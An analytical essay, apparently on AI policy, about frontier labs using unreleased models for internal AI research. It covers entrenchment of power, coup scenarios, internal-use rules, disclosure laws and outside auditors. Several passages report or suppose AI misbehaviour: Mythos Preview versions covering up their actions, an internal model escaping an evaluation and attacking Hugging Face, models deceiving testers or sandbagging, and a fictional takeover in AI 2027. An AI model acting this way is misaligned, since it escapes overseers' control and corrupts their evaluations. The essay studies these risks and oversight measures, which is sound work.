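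That result is impressive, but the problem had an unusually clear score. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Much safety work has no such score. For example, nobody can yet measure how far a model is from having no hidden goals. The experiment also does not establish that the agents needed a model the public could not use.

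Suppose the four months of safety research in the earlier example is how long the work would take without AI. With a private model that gives a speedup of 1.5, it would take about 2.7 months, so even a lab with a three-month lead could finish in time. With a public model and a speedup of 1.3, it would take about 3.1 months. Most of the saving comes from using AI at all, and the private model adds less than two weeks. These figures hold only if AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck as its models write more of it. If safety work needs more human checking than capabilities work, the same private model could leave safety work further behind.

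### Whether the leader is the careful lab

The argument works only if the careful lab is the leader, stays careful, and has less careful labs behind it. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the careful lab leads, because rankings of public models leave out private ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Anthropic is winning the race and regards this as a reason for suspicion, because Amodei is asking for trust while running a company that is beating OpenAI and preparing to go public. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. The conflict of interest is still a good reason to want someone other than the leader to judge which labs are careful, though it does not make the argument wrong.

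Anthropic's record on the second condition is mixed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in its August risk report, which also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A lab that publishes its mistakes is probably more careful than one that hides them, but Anthropic's good intentions did not prevent this lapse.

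METR, the outside reviewer with the best access, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR was criticising the report's argument and did not find that the risk was high. The criticism still matters because the case for a private lead depends on outsiders trusting a lab's assessment of models they cannot use.

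The third condition may weaken if Amodei also succeeds in getting rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a lab and check what it does. If followers keep copying safety practices in this way, they become more careful, and holding them back does less good. The argument for a private lead is therefore quite weak against a rival that matches Anthropic's practices.

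Secrecy could also make a careful lab's example harder for others to follow. Anthropic says that working with some of the world's most capable and widely used models gives it credibility with policymakers, and that developing safety practices inside a competitive company shows that others could adopt them and stay competitive. A lab that stopped selling its best models would lose some of this influence and the revenue that helps pay for its research.

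People who hold this view mainly answer these doubts by arguing that abstaining would be worse. If Anthropic left the frontier, they say, other labs would continue and one of them would take its place. Anthropic says it would lose a hard-won opportunity to develop safety practices and inform the public, though it does not want to keep its position "at all costs". Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also promises it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

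thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that moment, or why it would then stop. He also argues that a company racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, induces others to race, so the competitors it fears are partly responding to it. Amodei concedes that a lab can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. A careful lab could therefore stay near the front and give up some of its speed, which the reply about abstaining does not address.

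That reply is a persuasive argument against leaving the field, since the number of capable developers is growing. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier, and said that DeepSeek had joined them from China. The reply is much less persuasive as a defence of using the strongest possible model, as fast as possible, in secret. A lab can also benefit from the fourth and fifth steps without being careful. If OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek had the best private model, it too could lengthen its lead, and nothing would oblige it to spend the extra months on safety.

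## The case that it entrenches whichever lab leads

If labs take the lead for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are, private use of the best model helps whichever lab is ahead stay ahead.

In the earlier hypothetical, research runs 1.5 times as fast at a leader and 1.3 times as fast at a follower with only public models. A leader that always has a newer private model would therefore gain about 2.4 months of unaided research on that follower every year, and it would gain at least as much if it had no safety team.

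### What puts a lab in front

Computing power, talent and money mostly determine which lab leads. Lambert (2026) writes in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that startups running open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) struggle to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much capacity. He quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who thinks that talent is scarcer than money and that most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Patel considers the Chinese lab Moonshot about as skilled but far short of computing power, and says that DeepMind, Meta and xAI have regularly fallen behind Chinese labs while spending more.

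None of this has much to do with how carefully a lab works. Talent is a partial exception, because some researchers choose an employer for its safety practices, as Amodei says recruits to Anthropic have done. But strong researchers also want to work at the leading lab, even if it is careless. Care probably helps a lab a little, but not nearly enough to ensure that the careful lab wins.

A careless leading lab may gain more from its private model than a careful one would. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so Stix and colleagues expect pressure to weaken them for internal use. They add that a lab could gain a significant competitive advantage by giving a model wide permissions on the lab's own systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often fix a public model once outsiders notice a problem, but face no such pressure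 over internal use.

A leading lab probably gains little at present by skipping checks on a new model. Suppose it spends a month testing the model before its staff may use it, and meanwhile works at the follower's speed of 1.3. If the new model gives a speedup of 1.5, the lab loses 0.2 months of research, or about six days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would have lost about five hours of research to its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. If the new model gave a speedup of 3, a lab that tested it for a month would lose 1.7 months of research. The temptation to skip checks therefore grows as models become better at AI research, and a mistake could then also do more damage.

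### Anthropic's limits and its market position

On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the new safety measures limiting the model showed the company's intention to "protect, or entrench, their current lead."

Lambert's main evidence was that the company used visible filters for hacking and biology but not for AI research. He found the visible filters frustrating but coherent, and argued that the company would have used one for AI research too if safety had really been its first concern. He called the release a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics."

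Lambert was right to find it odd that Anthropic hid this limit but chose a visible filter for biological weapons. The secrecy could have an innocent explanation, since people trying to get around a visible filter learn something from every blocked request, but that reasoning would apply even more strongly to biological weapons. When Anthropic made the limit visible, Lambert praised the quick change but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

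The change removed the inconsistency but left the limit in place, and the limit is useful to Anthropic whatever its motive. Outsiders can't infer that motive from the limit, because a company could have chosen it out of concern about careless competitors or simply out of concern about competition.

Some AI safety researchers raised a different objection, which does not depend on Anthropic's motive. Academics, open-model developers and small labs get closer to the frontier partly by using larger labs' models. A leading lab that uses its best model for research but withholds that help from everyone else makes it harder for them to catch up. These critics also objected that a small group inside one company had decided overnight to put much of AI research in the same category as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

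OpenAI and Google hardly need what Anthropic is limiting, so the limit mostly holds back organisations that were unlikely to overtake Anthropic soon. This counts somewhat against Lambert's suspicion that Anthropic is defending its market, because a company doing that would worry most about its closest rivals. It also suggests that private access and limits of this kind entrench a small group of labs more than any single lab.

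### Lambert's case for open models

Lambert thinks open models are the safer course because no single private company will keep permanent control of such a powerful technology. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense earlier in 2026 persuaded him that the government will eventually want AI to be either under its own control or open, and he prefers open. The Fable 5 limit affected the relatively few people who study and build models outside the frontier labs, whom he regards as crucial to keeping the technology safe.

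The dispute with the Department of Defense only weakly supports the case for open models, because a government that objects to a company controlling AI may object even more to a model that can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Lambert makes a better argument in a November essay, writing that it would be easy to knock over open-source AI now and far harder to undo the resulting concentration of power. If he is right, it makes sense to keep open models going even when their present benefits are hard to measure.

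### From a private lead to political power

Lambert's worry is mostly about who controls the industry. Stix and colleagues describe how a private lead could become a threat to elected government. Their scenario starts with a lab that automates much of its own AI research. They assume that algorithms normally improve enough each year to cut the computing needed for a given result to a third, and that with AI doing the research the yearly improvement rises from 3 times to 9 times. The time *t*, in years, that the lab needs for a normal year's progress is then given by

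$$9^t = 3, \quad t = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so a year of progress takes six months. These gains come from better software, so the lab doesn't need new data centres to achieve them. Outsiders who track construction or chip purchases might notice nothing.

The lab then uses its models outside AI research. It can run as many copies as its computers allow, and they work without breaks, so it could outcompete companies that rely on people in almost any industry it chose to enter. Regulators would struggle to keep up, and unions would have little leverage over a company with few human workers. The lab might also develop abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis. This would be dangerous even if nobody planned to seize power, because power could gradually shift to the lab if a government came to depend on its models for strategic work.

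Deliberate entrenchment begins when an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model. The lab might keep the group small for an ordinary reason, such as fear of leaks. Its members might use the model for company business at first and only later for their own ends. People who abuse power in a company normally need employees to carry out their plans, and those employees leave records and may object. A capable enough model could do the work instead, including writing propaganda and finding people's psychological weaknesses.

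If the armed forces also relied heavily on AI, the group could attempt a coup by exploiting military systems that follow illegal orders or have hidden loyalties, or by hacking and taking over automated weapons. It could also develop weapons in secret or paralyse a country's defences before resistance formed. Stix and colleagues draw these routes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which treats exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main risk factors. People who want to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could reduce that need. Exclusive access removes another obstacle, because nobody else has a comparable model to detect or resist the plot.

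The scenario is hypothetical, and some parts are more plausible than others. Research gains from better software might well go unnoticed, but a workforce of AI copies large enough to take over other industries would need so many chips that suppliers and competitors would probably notice a lab buying them.

The scenario also depends on how many people inside the lab can use the model. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, and more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about unreleased models. With access that wide, a small group would find it hard to misuse a model without colleagues learning at least what it could do. A lab restricting its best model to a few executives would be a much worse sign than internal use in general, but the fear of theft and leaks gives labs a reason to restrict access in this way.

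### Why a lab's good opinion of itself proves little

The people who run a leading lab may sincerely believe that it is the careful one. Their belief is weak evidence that it is, because the leaders of a careless lab would probably say the same. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab has a 50% chance of being careful, and that 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would call themselves careful. Hearing the lab call itself careful should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 51%.

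The claim is common. Safe Superintelligence, a company that Stix and colleagues expect to keep its intermediate models private, makes the claim in its name. According to Futurism, Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic's hidden limit felt like a declaration that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Brown was giving his impression, not quoting Anthropic, but any leading lab that withholds a model from others on safety grounds must make some judgement of this kind.

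An action is better evidence that a lab is careful if it would be a sacrifice for a careless lab. Refusing to sell a model looks like a sacrifice, but a lab that keeps using the model internally also gains a research advantage, so the refusal doesn't clearly show that the lab is careful.

Jeremy Howard proposed a much clearer test in a thread that Willison quoted. The lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement, but he thinks a leading lab that does should accept this rule. He claims that under it the frontier would not advance, "by definition." This is wrong, because followers could use the best model to overtake the leader, and the leader could continue with its older models. The rule is still an excellent test of sincerity, because a lab that accepted it would give up the advantage that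 makes its motives suspect.

### Rival labs and lost leads

People who are less worried about entrenchment can point out that several labs have strong internal models at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2022, and neither company's private model kept the other from the frontier. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so its staff already had it when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022.

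This reply is a good answer to the fear that a single lab will dominate. If other labs had comparable models, a coup would also be less likely, since a group at one lab would not have exclusive access to powerful AI. The reply does little to address the concern about smaller developers, who could still be shut out by a handful of companies.

Open models reduce that problem but do not remove it. In December 2026 Lambert estimated that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models. Earlier American open models had trailed by eight or nine months. He was comparing Ergo with publicly available commercial models. If the closed labs' private models were another 3.5 months ahead, as in the Mythos case, Ergo would be more than nine months behind the models those labs' own staff could use.

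A lab can also lose its lead. OpenAI was the first to turn a chatbot into a mass-market product even though Anthropic had an early model, and Patel's examples suggest that a big budget does not protect a company from falling behind. But the models of 2022 did much less AI research than today's, so they could do less to prolong a lead. How reassuring these examples are therefore depends on how much current models speed up research and how quickly followers catch up, both of which are discussed later.

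### Open access also helps the careless

The most serious objection to open models is that bad actors would use them too. A forum post from early 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that nearly all of Amodei's proposed defences against dangerous AI assume that bad actors don't have a model's weights. Anyone who downloads a model can change it, including by removing its safeguards.

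The risk is now close. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, effectively admitted in a June warning that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers.

Lambert has changed his position slightly. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open model at the level of Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares. By the autumn he thought the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of hacking ability, and he saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after its release. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model.

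A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. The research organisation Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that closed models were finding most of the vulnerabilities. A few weeks without a disaster are weak evidence, because attackers may take longer than that to start using a new tool.

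Open models can also help defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes an attack by a closed model. Guardrails kept other closed models from helping the victim, but an open model was able to help. One case cannot settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, but it shows that restricting access can also harm security.

Supporters of open models also have their own interests. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that open models may reduce the concentration of power, but notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Nvidia's support may not last. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to end. Open models are a fragile check on the leading labs if a few sponsors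 can decide whether those models stay near the frontier.

A leading lab could address the concern about entrenchment without releasing its weights. It could sell its best model sooner, keep the filters on hacking and biology, and drop the limit on AI research. Academics and small developers would get back much of the help they had lost, and attackers would not get the weights. But careless AI developers would get the same help, which is what Anthropic says it fears. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on whether the leading labs use their extra time for safety.

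## The case for restricting internal use rather than release

If a leading lab sold its best model sooner, outsiders would get more help from it, but the lab's own researchers would still have used it first. Some people who fear losing control of AI think labs or governments should restrict this first use. At present they mostly restrict release, holding a new model back from the public until it passes tests while the lab uses it for AI research.

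The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment* on its notes blog in mid-2026. The post tentatively advises against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use.

### Why a check at release may come too late

The post describes AI development as a loop. A lab finishes a model and uses it for AI research, which produces a more capable successor. The lab then releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to. Otherwise, it becomes the lab's new research model and the loop repeats.

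In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the catastrophe follows a release, but the model behind it gets its goals earlier, while the previous model is helping to build it. A check at release would therefore come after those goals were set. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 automates all of a company's AI research and builds Agent-5, which has goals that people did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Humanity survives until 2030, but by then it is far too late for a safety test. Because the scenario is fiction, it illustrates the order of events but is not evidence that they are likely.

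A lab could in principle refuse to release a model capable of taking over. The post argues that this would probably fail, because the model might behave well during tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. A lab or country in a race would also want to release it anyway because it would be so useful. Even if they held it back, the model might escape or be stolen. One reader commented that a takeover is much more likely to start inside the lab, which would make a check at release even less useful.

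Some of these reasons also count against an earlier check. A model that can deceive its testers before release may also be able to deceive them before internal use. Checking earlier helps only if labs can catch a model while it is still too weak to hide its goals. Anthropic caught early versions of Mythos Preview covering up their actions, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows how many cases the company missed.

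The argument gets stronger as models do more of the research. As long as people still choose the experiments and review much of the code, a model has limited influence on its successor's goals. Writing training data and grading answers are partial exceptions, because both directly affect how the next model behaves.

A more modest argument doesn't depend on an AI takeover. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasted AI with products such as cars, which manufacturers crash-test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can harm the public before release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues unintended goals while the lab is training or using it.

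METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A lab can end the risk from customers' or staff's use by withdrawing their access, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as the lab keeps them. Neither delaying release nor banning internal use would prevent theft.

METR still considers testing before release necessary, but at a minimum it wants labs to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use as well. It also recommends that they forecast a model's abilities before training it, monitor internal use and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. A year later, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was an early check of roughly this kind.

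The best evidence for METR's view is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. A test required only before release would not have applied to it. But the model escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a ban on using it for AI research would not have prevented the attack either, though better containment would have.

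### What the public gains from a small gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* also argues that a large gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones is harmful in itself. AI may advance faster than society can understand it, because most people have only seen older models. A few people inside the lab have abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders miss out on useful applications, including help with safety research and coordinating a response to AI.

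Giving the model to selected partners would secure some of these benefits, but the author guesses that it would miss most of them. People learn more about what a model can do from a general release, and far more of them notice. This seems right for public awareness but is less convincing for security, since the partners in Project Glasswing found thousands of serious flaws without a public release.

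The author therefore tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and considers the risk of a global catastrophe from a model at that level quite low. The author counts Mythos as still withheld after four months, although Anthropic had by then briefly sold the filtered Fable 5.

An obvious objection is that members of the public would misuse a stronger model. The author replies that delaying release probably does reduce misuse over weeks or months, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear, because early releases also teach people about the risks and let more of them build defences. In the long run, the author thinks delay is probably harmful if the worst dangers come from technologies that much more advanced AI will invent, since the outcome would then depend on how well society has handled AI generally.

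Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks. But a lab can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas security staff often need the same help as hackers. Releasing a model quickly with a strict biology filter would therefore avoid some of the danger.

The post seriously considers the opposite policy, which someone worried about misuse might prefer. Labs could permanently keep public models well behind the frontier so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This would cost the labs a lot of revenue, and it would work only if every lab kept to it. If one lab broke from the policy and released a much stronger model, society would face a sudden jump in capability that it had not prepared for. The policy already looks hard to sustain. Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's hacking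 ability by the autumn, and Anthropic could not have stopped GLM-5.3's release.

The case for a small gap is therefore weaker for the first model that could help someone kill large numbers of people than for Mythos. The author accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. Delay could also be a useful first step towards restricting internal use. The author asks people who support delay for that reason to say so, at least to themselves.

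### Releasing a model before using it for research

The post's most radical proposal, made in a footnote, is that companies should release models that can fully or nearly automate AI research before using them for that research themselves. A model too dangerous to use either inside or outside the lab may also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade someone to deploy it.

One drawback of restricting internal use is that labs would learn less about a model before releasing it. Staff who work with a model every day may notice bad behaviour that a short test misses. The author gives this some weight but would rather see a new model used first where less is at stake than in AI research.

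*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) turns the idea into a possible regulation. Labs could use a model for AI research only after a set number of months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. They could sell newer models immediately. The result would probably be what the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets a model before the lab's researchers can use it to develop the next one.

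In the earlier hypothetical, with speedups of 1.5 and 1.3, the nine-month rule would remove the 2.4 months of extra research a year that the leader gained from private access. If new models gave a speedup of 3 and older ones 1.5, the rule would halve the pace of research at every lab it covered.

The rule would therefore slow AI development only a little if AI is not very good at AI research, and a great deal if it is. Lifland and colleagues hope this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to a successor.

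Releasing strong models helps trailing labs, and *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this may be the biggest drawback of its advice. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback but doesn't estimate either.

It does suggest blocking customers from using the model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. That would protect the leader's margin, but it concedes part of the argument about power. Once the leader used the model for its own research, it would again have help that nobody else could get, even though the public could use the model for everything else. A nine-month rule for all American labs handles this better because it binds the leader and its domestic rivals equally.

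Chinese labs would not have to obey an American rule, so they could use a newly released American model for research while its developer was still waiting. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower progress at American labs would also leave Chinese labs less to distil or steal, and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. If this is right, the United States could try such a rule alone for a limited time, but could not keep it indefinitely without an agreement.

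### If only the leader had to abstain

Jeremy Howard's proposal, which Willison quoted on 10 June, would bar only the leading lab from using its top model for frontier work. It would work better as a test of sincerity than as a general policy.

Suppose the leader is ahead by two months of unaided research. Using its older models, it works at 1.3 times the unaided speed, while a follower using the leader's best model works at 1.5 times. The follower gains 0.2 months every month and catches up after ten. Once it takes the lead, it has to slow down too. On these assumptions, the rule would keep any one lab from pulling far ahead, but it would slow the frontier only slightly, by about 13%, from 1.5 to 1.3 times the unaided speed.

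The restriction would also reward a lab for appearing to be second. Rankings cover mostly public models, so a lab with the strongest internal model could avoid the restriction by not releasing it, and the gap between internal and public models would grow. To prevent this, someone would have to test internal models as well.

A lab might then deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues discuss this problem for their own proposals and think auditors could probably detect it. Auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and use AI to search the lab's research records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

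Checking that a lab has abstained is harder still. An engineer may ask a model to repair a program that both serves customers and prepares training data. Exceptions for safety research would be reasonable, but a lab could describe much of its ordinary research as safety research. A model's age can also be unclear. Staff at Anthropic used several successive versions of Mythos Preview, and a lab could keep updating an old model without calling it new.

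An inspector inside a lab would at least know which project a piece of code belonged to, which is usually impossible to determine by filtering customers' requests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors with access to a model's activity could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. They may be right about large projects, such as preparing a training run, but auditors would probably miss small favours between colleagues.

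Counting computing power may be easier than judging what each request is for. Lifland and colleagues would also consider requiring labs to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Labs would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share. If a lab secretly used that share to improve its models, it would pay the full cost while its competitors got the benefits.

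This would limit internal use without an inspector having to read every request, though it too has loopholes. A friendly customer could use the model to write training data and sell the data back to the lab. The proposal would therefore also forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

### What existing laws cover

None of the current American or European laws described here prevents a lab from using its best model for AI research, but some require the lab to assess the risks and report them to a regulator. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules as they stood in January 2026.

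| Law | What begins at release | What reaches internal use | Time limit for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | A published risk framework and confidential quarterly summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public transparency report | The same as in California, plus registration of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
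| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | A detailed report on the model | A general safety framework and risk assessments during development, where the Act applies | "Without undue delay" |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deploying a model, in almost the same words, as making it available to a third party. A release to partners such as those in Project Glasswing therefore seems to count as deployment, so a lab may have to publish a report well before the public can use the model. A lab that keeps the model for its own staff does not have to publish one.

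Large developers have other duties that do cover internal use. Their published frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could argue that months of experiments by its researchers count only as development.

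Developers must also send regulators summaries of their risk assessments. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, this covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI points out that the state receives only what a developer chooses to assess, so a lab can reveal less by investigating less. That incentive is a serious flaw. The summaries also contain no raw test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

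New York's law makes large developers register every two years, so its regulator at least knows which companies to ask. California's law has no such requirement, but it protects employees who report serious risks, which New York's does not. That protection may matter more for internal models, because a regulator is unlikely to hear about a secret model from anyone except its developer or a whistleblower.

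CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois as having a law similar to California's. A general similarity between Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 doesn't show how much the Illinois law covers internal use.

It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a lab uses only internally. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper argue that a lab does this when it connects a model to its tools and uses it for work, and that the Act then treats the model as if it were on the market. They also argue that labs cannot rely on the exemption for scientific research, because improving a commercial product is a different purpose. LawAI considers the Act's application to purely internal models less certain.

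Even on the broader reading, European regulators learn much less about an internal model than about a released one. Companies that sign the code of practice must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they only have to submit the detailed report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, when they place the model on the market.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the laws

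OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office, but it is debatable whether the Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission reads the definition as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

The Act might not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the attackers got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

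In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and LawAI thinks this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California law probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack either. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model used that many.

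*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that laws of this kind may widen the gap, because some of their duties apply only to labs that release a model. The effect of SB 53 is probably small, since Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its major models. The risk is greater under a law that imposes heavy duties at release and none before it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is close to such a law. It would let the government demand code, training data and weights, but it would be enforced mainly by banning release, which would have little effect on a lab that never releases a model.

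The post raises a similar concern about making labs liable for harm, namely that internal use does not harm outsiders directly. The Hugging Face attack is a clear counterexample. A well-written liability law could cover harm by an internal model as easily as harm by a public one.

### What labs could disclose

Several groups want labs to explain a model's internal use when it begins. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a lab write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. Their format is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU's code of practice at once. To keep the work manageable, a lab could usually limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous model. It would share details about the risk posed by its own employees mainly with regulators, in confidence.

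*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the information a lab could disclose into four groups: what the models can do, how the lab uses them, how it keeps them safe, and who makes the decisions. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each.

This debate should consider a model's capabilities together with how the lab uses it, because a high test score means little for the race if only a few people may run the model, and much more if thousands of agents use it to prepare the next training run. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, asks labs to publish information about trends in automated AI research so that outside experts can study them.

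Stix and colleagues propose involving the government earlier. Before using a model internally, a lab would write a system card and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. One new body inside the lab would supervise decisions about internal use, and another would help enforce them. Each employee's level of access would depend on what their work required. Stix and colleagues drew on the rules for dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, which can apply long before there is a product to sell.

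Confidential reports would help a regulator spot a dangerous model but would do little to raise the public awareness that *Beware delaying public deployment* calls for. However, METR notes that openness can conflict with security, and a detailed public account of how a model speeds up research would help competitors. A reasonable compromise would be for labs to publicly disclose a model's existence, general abilities and main internal uses, and to give regulators the rest.

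LawAI proposes that California replace the summaries with quarterly reports on specified risks, including those from automated AI research and internal use, so that a lab could no longer reduce its disclosures by assessing less. Labs would have to report a model that got around its controls or attacked a computer system, even if nobody was hurt. The duty would apply to all of a developer's general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training. The state could also demand records and have outside experts examine the systems involved.

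### Outside evaluators inside the labs

A lab's report is only as reliable as the lab unless someone else can check it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could do so.

Lifland and colleagues distinguish several levels of auditor access. At a low level, a lab answers questions or runs tests for the auditor. At a higher level, the auditor can use the company's systems much as an employee can, which METR has been able to do at Anthropic. An embedded auditor, who works in the building, has still more access. They can follow up an odd remark in a meeting and may notice a model that no one mentioned.

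Such evaluators would be well placed to enforce most of these restrictions on internal use. They could see which model the research teams were using, how old it was and what share of the lab's computing power it used. But a lab that chooses its own evaluators can pick friendly ones, or end the arrangement after a critical report. Evaluators who see trade secrets will have to agree to some confidentiality, and the public needs to know whether they may still warn a regulator.

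California may require outside evaluation. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal would require frontier labs to have an independent organisation on site for regular audits. Others would create a "kill switch" for frontier models and add incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to those that labs must report.

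California has already begun to prepare for this. Earlier in 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up certification for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

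It is less clear how much progress Anthropic and OpenAI have made on their own promises. Anthropic has an advantage because METR has already worked there with employee-level access. Evaluators will be much more useful if they see a lab's next model before the lab starts using it for research. If they see it only when the lab is preparing to sell it, they will repeat the mistake METR described in January 2025.

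## How much faster unreleased models make AI research

METR has used its access to Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Employees put their own gains at around twelvefold, and in one of the company's tests, a model made training code run 52 times faster. These numbers differ so much mainly because the first measures the pace of model improvement, the second employees' own gains, and the third the speed of training code.

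A lab can measure how much of its work AI does, test a model on a single task, estimate how much more each researcher gets done, or estimate how much faster its models improve. This last figure matters most in a race between labs and is the hardest to measure. Even a lab that measured it perfectly would not know how much advantage its private model gives it over competitors, since they use AI too.

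### The share of the work that AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote.

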